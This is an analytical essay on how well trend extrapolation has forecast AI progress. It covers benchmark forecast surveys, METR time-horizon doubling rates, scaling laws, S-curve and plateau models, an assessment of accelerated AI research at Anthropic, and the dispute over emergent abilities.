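Later forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the best results of 2025. The last column of the table compares the actual gain with the forecast gain, on the logistic scale for the four percentage scores and in plain units for RE-Bench. The starting score comes from OpenAI's o3 where that model had set a new record around the time the survey opened.

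| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 137% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 193% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 48% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks only slightly too high in percentage points. But the scores were close to the maximum, where small differences in percentage points are large on the logistic scale, and on that scale the models made only half the expected progress. They passed 88 per cent in April 2026, about four months later than forecast.

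Progress on Cybench was twice as fast as forecast. Epoch AI concludes from the respondents' stated reasons that many of them, instead of extending the existing trend, reasoned that the test was hard or that companies would hesitate to publish high cybersecurity scores. This is a small piece of evidence for forecasting from trends, drawn from people who all answered the same question.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. People can make similar forecasts of next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean.

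Extrapolation worked less well outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Respondents also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

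The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the next round of forecasting questions, which cover benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. They run to the end of December, so nobody can score them yet.

### The seven-month trend, twenty months later

METR's trend allows a cleaner test because anyone could extrapolate from its published figures. In March 2025 the best model had a 50 per cent time horizon of about one hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by 20 months, or 2.9 doublings, gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

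| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months (models of 2024 alone) | about 100 hours |
| Measured | up to 27 hours |

The long trend was too low by a factor of nearly four. It would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027, about 13 months later than the models did. The faster trend from 2024 was too high by the same factor. The two measurements imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) had fitted almost the same rate in October, a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, but their data already covered most of the 20 months, so their fit was a description rather than a forecast.

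METR's tasks also changed twice during the period. The starting point was about an hour on both the original and January 2026 versions, but horizons grew faster on the newer one, by about 2.3-fold for every doubling on the original tasks. That ratio is based on only seven models and may not have held throughout. If it did, 27 hours on the newer tasks would correspond to about 16 on the original ones, still more than twice the forecast.

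Farmer and Lafond's formula helps show how large this miss is. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year in logarithmic units, which their rule associates with a typical yearly shock of about 0.92. For a forecast 20 months ahead based on six years of history, the typical error is then a factor of about 3.8. A forecaster using this rule in March 2025 would have predicted 7 hours, with anything from 2 to 28 quite possible. This applies the rule outside the data behind it, since METR's horizons are not costs and improved faster than any of the 53 technologies. Still, it suggests that the forecast missed by about as much as such forecasts usually do, and that the mistake would have been to give 7 hours without a range.

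Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar forecast in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed that growth might have sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

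A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra's new guess for the horizon was over 100 hours.

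So far the January forecast has been more accurate than the revised one. The November measurement of 27 hours is close to the January median and about a quarter of the revised forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair to the revision, because it concerned tasks like those in METR's older collection and the year has a few weeks left. But one very uncertain measurement, for Claude Opus 4.6, was a weak reason to raise the forecast fourfold.

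In January, Cotra forecast that the top ECI score would reach 169 by the end of 2026, roughly the record at the time plus growth of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

Other forecasters seem to have stayed with the old rate for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened in April 2026, when the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR's rate for the 50 per cent horizons of recent models would have given a forecast of nearly six hours.

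### Forecasting from training compute

All these forecasts extend progress along the calendar. But models don't improve because time passes, and some researchers forecast from the computation that goes into them instead. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how well a larger model will predict text. A well-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

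L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, the text-prediction error described earlier. N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers the predicted loss to 1.86. The formula never gives a loss below 1.69, however large the model or the amount of text.

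Such formulas can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Test scores were harder to predict. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's results on part of the programming test HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, though less reliably on the easiest problems. It couldn't predict every ability. On one task, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 answered almost everything correctly.

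A formula for loss doesn't predict which questions a model will start to answer correctly after a given improvement, and the relationship between loss and accuracy differs from test to test. Like perplexity, the formula also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

Compute can still help forecasters who combine it with other evidence. In 2022, Steinhardt reasoned that higher MMLU scores would come mainly from larger models, and they did. He underestimated the gain because he estimated the effect of size with data held constant, while developers usually train larger models on more data.

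Cost forecasts for older technologies are a close parallel to forecasts of AI progress. Wright's law predicts cost from production, much as a scaling law predicts loss from compute, while Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone. Nagy and colleagues found that the two perform almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law is only slightly better and that the two laws usually err in the same direction.

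Training compute has also grown roughly exponentially, so a compute-based forecast probably adds little to a calendar-based one unless spending on compute departs from its trend. Only a compute-based forecast accounts for such a change, but it requires predicting both the spending and how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

### Comparing trends with arguments in principle

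These scored forecasts have dates and numbers, which most arguments about what machines can never do lack. It would be unfair to compare the forecasters' good results in 2025 with the failed claims about limits, because predicting that next year's score will be somewhat higher is much easier than making a correct claim about all future systems. It would be equally unfair to use Kurzweil's 7 per cent against METR's chart. None of these results is evidence for or against Searle's or Lucas's arguments, which are compatible with any score.

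Forecasts can be compared fairly with a claim about limits only if the claim implies a score. The claim that "this kind of system has gone about as far as it can" implies that the best scores will stay roughly where they are. On all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. On Cybench, the forecasters missed by 20 points, compared with 47 for a forecast of no change. On SWE-bench Verified, their worst result on the logistic scale, they missed by 7 points, compared with 9 for a forecast of no change.

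For MATH in 2022 the difference was small, with errors of about 38 and 43 points. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what machine learning could do. Both the forecasters and this critic underestimated progress, but the forecasters had given a number, so they could measure their error within a year.

The comparison covers tests that their makers chose partly because scores had room to rise, in a period of heavy investment in AI. The forecasts also looked only a short way ahead. The longest of those scored here, Hypermind's for MATH in 2025, looked four years ahead and was wrong by more than 40 points. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated its forecasters are.

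## Can anyone tell when a trend will slow down or speed up?

Forecasters who extended METR's trend in March 2025 could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction, depending on which doubling time they used. They needed to know whether growth was about to speed up or slow down, and when it would level off, since nothing grows exponentially forever.

### Two curves that start out alike

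Suppose time horizons start at 1 minute. They might double every period without end, or they might follow an S-curve that begins at the same rate and levels off at some ceiling.

| Period | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
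| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

After six periods, the lower S-curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential. METR's 95 per cent intervals usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, so nobody could detect a gap that small. Nobody could estimate the ceiling from the data either, because raising it tenfold changes the sixth value only from 60 to 64.

By the tenth period the exponential is twice as high as the lower S-curve, which has just passed its midpoint. For any S-curve with a high ceiling, the gap at the midpoint is about the same. A twofold error in a single measurement can therefore hide an S-curve until it is halfway to its ceiling, though measurements of several models would reveal it somewhat sooner.

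### The Wharton plateau model

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They concluded that the curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but had put the midpoint far in the future.

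The choice of error measure has a lot to do with this. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Measured horizons were about 100 minutes in June 2025, so an S-curve with its midpoint there levels off at roughly 200 minutes. Such a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, although METR had measured about five minutes. That is too low by more than a factor of ten, but in minutes the error is smaller than one of 7 or 8 per cent on GPT-5. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the eight models with horizons above 20 minutes, all from the last fifteen months of the data.

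The S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (average squared errors of 27 and 340). But METR had not chosen its curve to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They also tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually pass closer to known points, whether or not it predicts the next one.

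Their second model describes a cause. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

B is the base model's ability and R is what reasoning training adds. Both are S-curves in the release date d, R is zero for models without such training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Suppose that over five periods base ability is 1, 4, 8, 9 and 9, and reasoning multiplies it by 1, 1, 2, 7 and 9. The totals are 1, 4, 16, 63 and 81. Someone who had seen only the first four totals would report roughly fourfold growth every period and expect about 250 next.

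On this view, an exponential trend in AI is a series of S-curves, and it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then ever more slowly as its components level off, and hardly at all after the last midpoint. They put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will follow.

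The second midpoint came more than six months after the newest AI model in the data. The data covered only the rising part of the reasoning curve, so the levelling-off came from assuming an S-curve. The statistical model also had six adjustable numbers, fitted to 15 AI models.

Later measurements went against both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. Before the paper appeared, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for it on the same tasks, well above the S-curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. The confidence interval reached down to 109 minutes, so this result did not refute the S-curve by itself. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the 27-hour horizon from November is about eight times the ceiling. The product model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattens. The seven-month trend was already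 far too low by November, so the product model's forecast was even further off.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that the data of early 2026 could not rule out a plateau. But they also made the much stronger claim that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, and their fit was never good evidence for that.

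### Alexander's rule

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepted that every exponential flattens eventually, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, but pointed out that the flattening needn't start just when somebody analyses the trend. United Nations forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power year after year.

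Alexander says the best remedy is to understand what drives the trend. A forecaster who understands nothing about the trend should expect it to last about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years.

That figure assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it lasts less than two more years, its whole life will be under nine years, and more than 7/9 of it is already over. A random moment falls that late with probability 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of ending within seven years. (Seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves room for extremely long lives.)

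The result depends heavily on what counts as the trend.

| Trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth of training compute since 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's era, since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth of the ECI since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The last row is the most awkward for Alexander. He applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, which includes speeding up. If the rate nearly doubled in 2024, the trend forecasters are now extending is only two years old, and the rule gives it an even chance of changing by 2028, without indicating whether it will speed up or slow down.

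It is also doubtful that we are looking at the trend at a random moment. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become famous or begun to look shaky, and either could make an early end more likely than the rule implies. The simplest way to allow for this is to raise 7/9 to some power. Squaring it gives a 40 per cent chance of an end within two years, and taking its square root gives 12 per cent. We would need a collection of past trends to know which power is right. Alexander admits he doesn't know what his assumed distribution means for AI.

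His false plateaus don't supply that collection, since he chose them for being false. Another of his examples, the airspeed record, did level off. It rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He thinks a good engineer could have calculated that limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to exceed it. The rule is mostly useful as a check on people who expect a plateau but can't name a cause. Ge and colleagues did name a cause, though they had little data for dating it.

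### GPT-4's long lead

The clearest false plateau in recent AI came after GPT-4. In data that Epoch AI published for an analysis of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 the following February, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April. The frontier rose by 1.5 points in those thirteen months. At the earlier rate, it would have risen by about 9. Time horizons on METR's original tasks also rose little, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later.

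Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers believed capabilities were levelling off. Then o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. A line drawn from GPT-4 at the old rate of about 8 points a year would have reached 140 by that month, so the frontier was slightly above the earlier trend.

Other developers' progress gave some warning that the plateau might end. Between July 2023 and February 2024, Anthropic's best score rose from 119.2 to 126.6. Meta's best open-weight model gained 14 points between July 2023 and July 2024. The frontier line didn't show these gains because it records only the leader, which was GPT-4 for most of that period. The gains were a reason to suspect that one company's head start explained much of the flat stretch. They didn't prove that the plateau would end, because it is easier to catch up with a known system than to go beyond it.

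A milder version of the same mistake followed in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, its host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts expected human-level AI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

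These cases suggest that a forecaster who sees a flat year should compare it with the usual gap between records and with the size of the measurement errors. ECI scores from 2023 and 2024 had uncertainty intervals about 13 points wide, which is more than a normal year's gain.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with a single bend at each of 5,000 possible dates and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method showed growth about 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

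The ECI's rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.85, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI penalised it for its extra adjustable numbers. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line still scored better in 90 per cent of the samples under one standard penalty and in about 80 per cent under a stricter one.

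The chosen date is also when GPT-4's long lead ended, so the line before it includes the flat year and the line after it includes the months in which the frontier caught up. Once the catching-up was over, the frontier rose at 12.7 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is clearly faster than 8 points a year, but the lasting acceleration was probably closer to one and a half times than to double.

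In April 2026 Epoch AI ran the kind of test that Ge and colleagues lacked. It fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, checked their predictions over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

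Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the test could not distinguish a faster but steady rate from one that is still rising. Most of the evidence also comes from programming and mathematics, where training in reasoning works best and a computer can check the answers. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI identified the April 2024 acceleration using data that ran to the end of 2025. A long delay was almost unavoidable, because two trend lines whose slopes differ by 7 points a year take about eleven months to separate by 6.4 points, half the width of the interval around GPT-4o's score. Anyone who announced an acceleration in the summer of 2024 would have been right, but with very little evidence.

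### The speed-up at Anthropic

Looking inside a company can shorten the delay, because newer models exist there and staff know what went into them. METR did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team studied internal scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true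 factor were 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The record score on the public ECI rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is about 1.5 times the usual 14 points a year, close to the 1.4 estimate, though measuring over a period that ends on a new record overstates the rate.

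Outsiders could not have made the same estimate, because it includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. An earlier calculation without the newest models gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, without a change in the rate. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

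METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls the estimate tentative, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was much surer that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

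Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most want to know. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions.

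In October, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article about the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company had seen no significant overall speed-up in AI research, although AI wrote more than three-quarters of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed human edits. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

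The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind's figures imply a rate 1.3 times as fast, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. About six months of data are too few to confirm or rule out such a change. The week Google released Argon to the public, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models already helped to build their successors. His statement can be true even if the index shows no clear change, since AI can do much of the work before its effect exceeds the index's noise.

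### Causes to watch

**Training compute** is the easiest cause to foresee, because companies plan data centres years before they open. If its growth slows, progress will probably slow too unless something else makes up for it. But METR's finding shows that progress can speed up without it, so a forecaster watching only compute would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

How developers divide their compute can also help predict a slowdown. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of a company's training compute, and the company increases that amount twentyfold a year while its total training compute grows fourfold. The share rises to 5 per cent after one year and 25 per cent after two. It can then rise at most fourfold more, after which reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. A forecaster who knew these numbers could predict a slowdown two years ahead,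 even while scores were still rising as fast as before.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is harder to track, as the very wide range of Ho and colleagues' estimates showed. Companies have better figures but rarely publish them.

**Money** pays for the compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration may come from adding together two steady trends. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

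If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, 223 and then 1,429 over three years. The total grows by factors of 4.1, 4.9 and 6.4, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total's growth rate will approach tenfold a year as the faster company comes to dominate, and then stop rising.

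Tenfold annual growth can't continue for long either. Three years of it would take the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 trillion at the end of 2028, around a quarter of the world's economic output. Revenue growth must therefore slow within a few years. Growth in compute spending will eventually have to slow too, though investors can delay that by lending against future sales.

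**AI's own research work** could speed up the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the eightfold increase implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

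The gain is so much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding took 60 per cent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same work would take 47.5 per cent of the time, a gain of about 2.1 times. Even instant coding would raise the gain only to 2.5 times, because the other 40 per cent of the job would take as long as before. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated their own gain at about twelvefold on average. That could be right only if AI had sped up nearly every part of their work. METR treated these answers, from informal polls on Slack, as very weak evidence.

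Future progress depends on whether AI also takes over the slow parts. METR reported that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no limit in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of those limits had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

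## Can trends foresee abilities that no system yet has?

If every AI system fails a task, the trend line is flat at zero, and extending it predicts that AI will always fail. Erdil argued in March 2025 that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do a little, but that it doesn't work for tasks AI can't do at all. For those tasks, he would work out what they require and when developers will have it. He also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate that value.

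### Forecasts tied to the AI of their day

Erdil begins with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations. He quotes its statement that the tasks computers can perform ultimately depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, overturned this within a decade, since nobody writes the rules that a language model follows.

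Frey and Osborne's study was more forward-looking than the quotation suggests. They went on to say that machine learning was already taking computers beyond explicit rules, for example in driving and reading handwriting. They thought that, with enough data, engineers could automate almost anything except work that needs creativity, social intelligence or the handling of irregular objects. They expected algorithms to learn programming from large collections of code and eventually outdo human programmers.

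Their mistake was mostly about creativity. They assumed that programmers would have to define human creative values clearly enough to encode them, and thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative jobs in the coming decades. In a reappraisal ten years later, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors at low risk. By then GPT-4 was writing essays and other models were making pictures on request. Their forecast was about whole occupations, though, so a program that writes articles doesn't refute it by itself. Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts* quotes Frey as still expecting the same bottlenecks to limit automation unless there are major breakthroughs.

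Erdil's second case is the view of AI as "prediction machines", from a book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems learned from labelled examples to predict a label or a number, and the book examined what would happen as the cost of prediction fell. Erdil counts this as a failed extrapolation because generative models came next. The description has held up better than he allows, since a language model predicts the next token. But it gave readers no way to foresee that predicting text would produce essays, programs and proofs.

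In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table in Harvard Business Review of what AI could do at the time. Erdil points out that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Ng was describing the present, so the omissions weren't errors. But a forecaster who expected only improvements in the abilities Ng listed would have missed all five.

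The last case is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages. A study had found that only 23 per cent of the tasks computer vision could take over were worth automating, and applying that share to the 20 per cent leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Automation saves 30 per cent of the labour cost on those tasks, and labour is half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15 per cent. That is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6 per cent, which multiplied by 4.6 per cent gives about 0.8 per cent.

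The calculation is reasonable for a cheaper and better version of the AI of 2024. But if AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks and 80 per cent of those were worth automating, the same calculation would give about 8.5 per cent. The estimate covers the ten years to 2034, so nobody can check it yet.

All four cases start from a description of AI at one moment, whereas METR's chart extends a series of measurements. Erdil chose the cases because they turned out badly or because he thinks they will. They are good evidence against assuming that future AI will resemble present AI, but weak evidence about trend lines. But trend lines have the same problem when a score is stuck at zero.

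### Why a score can stay at zero while ability grows

LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that steps are independent, which implies that a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a 30-step answer correctly with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
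| 99% | 95% | 74% |

On a test of 100 questions with 30 steps each, the first model and many weaker ones would most likely score zero, so a chart of their scores would show no progress. The five-step test shows progress much earlier. A forecaster who knew the accuracy per step could have predicted the rise in scores on the 30-step test before it began.

However, real steps are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that drop would have taken about 69 turns.

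To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models were largely unaffected. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. A forecast from first-turn accuracy would therefore have overestimated ordinary models and missed the large gain from reasoning.

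### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores jumped. The same happened with Google's LaMDA at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

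One of their examples also counts against the idea that a model's design prevented it from learning a task. In the Word in Context test, a model must tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when shown a single example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason, perhaps because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM kept that general design but used about eight times as much training compute, and it did better than guessing.

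Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of the jumps to scoring. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, which produces the pattern in the table above. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead, performance improved smoothly with size. By adding test questions, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy had been above zero all along.

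The other rule gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose three successive models give the right option a probability of 20, 24 and 28 per cent, while the likeliest wrong option gets 27, 26 and 25. The models score 0, 0 and 1, although the probability of the right option rises steadily.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but they doubted that this explained everything. Later experiments support their doubt. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability of the right answer on MMLU and on a similar collection of Chinese exams. Even on this continuous measure, performance improved markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

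Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Of the other 28, some improved in sudden jumps, some were noisy, and some got worse. The pattern could also change with details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices. In 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues summarised the dispute in *Small-Scale Experiments*, writing that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

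Some of the remaining suddenness comes from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that results on some tasks fell into two clusters, success and failure. Suppose 10 per cent of small models, 40 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of large ones acquire an ability. A company that trains one of each is most likely to see failure, failure and success, and report a jump, although the odds rose gradually.

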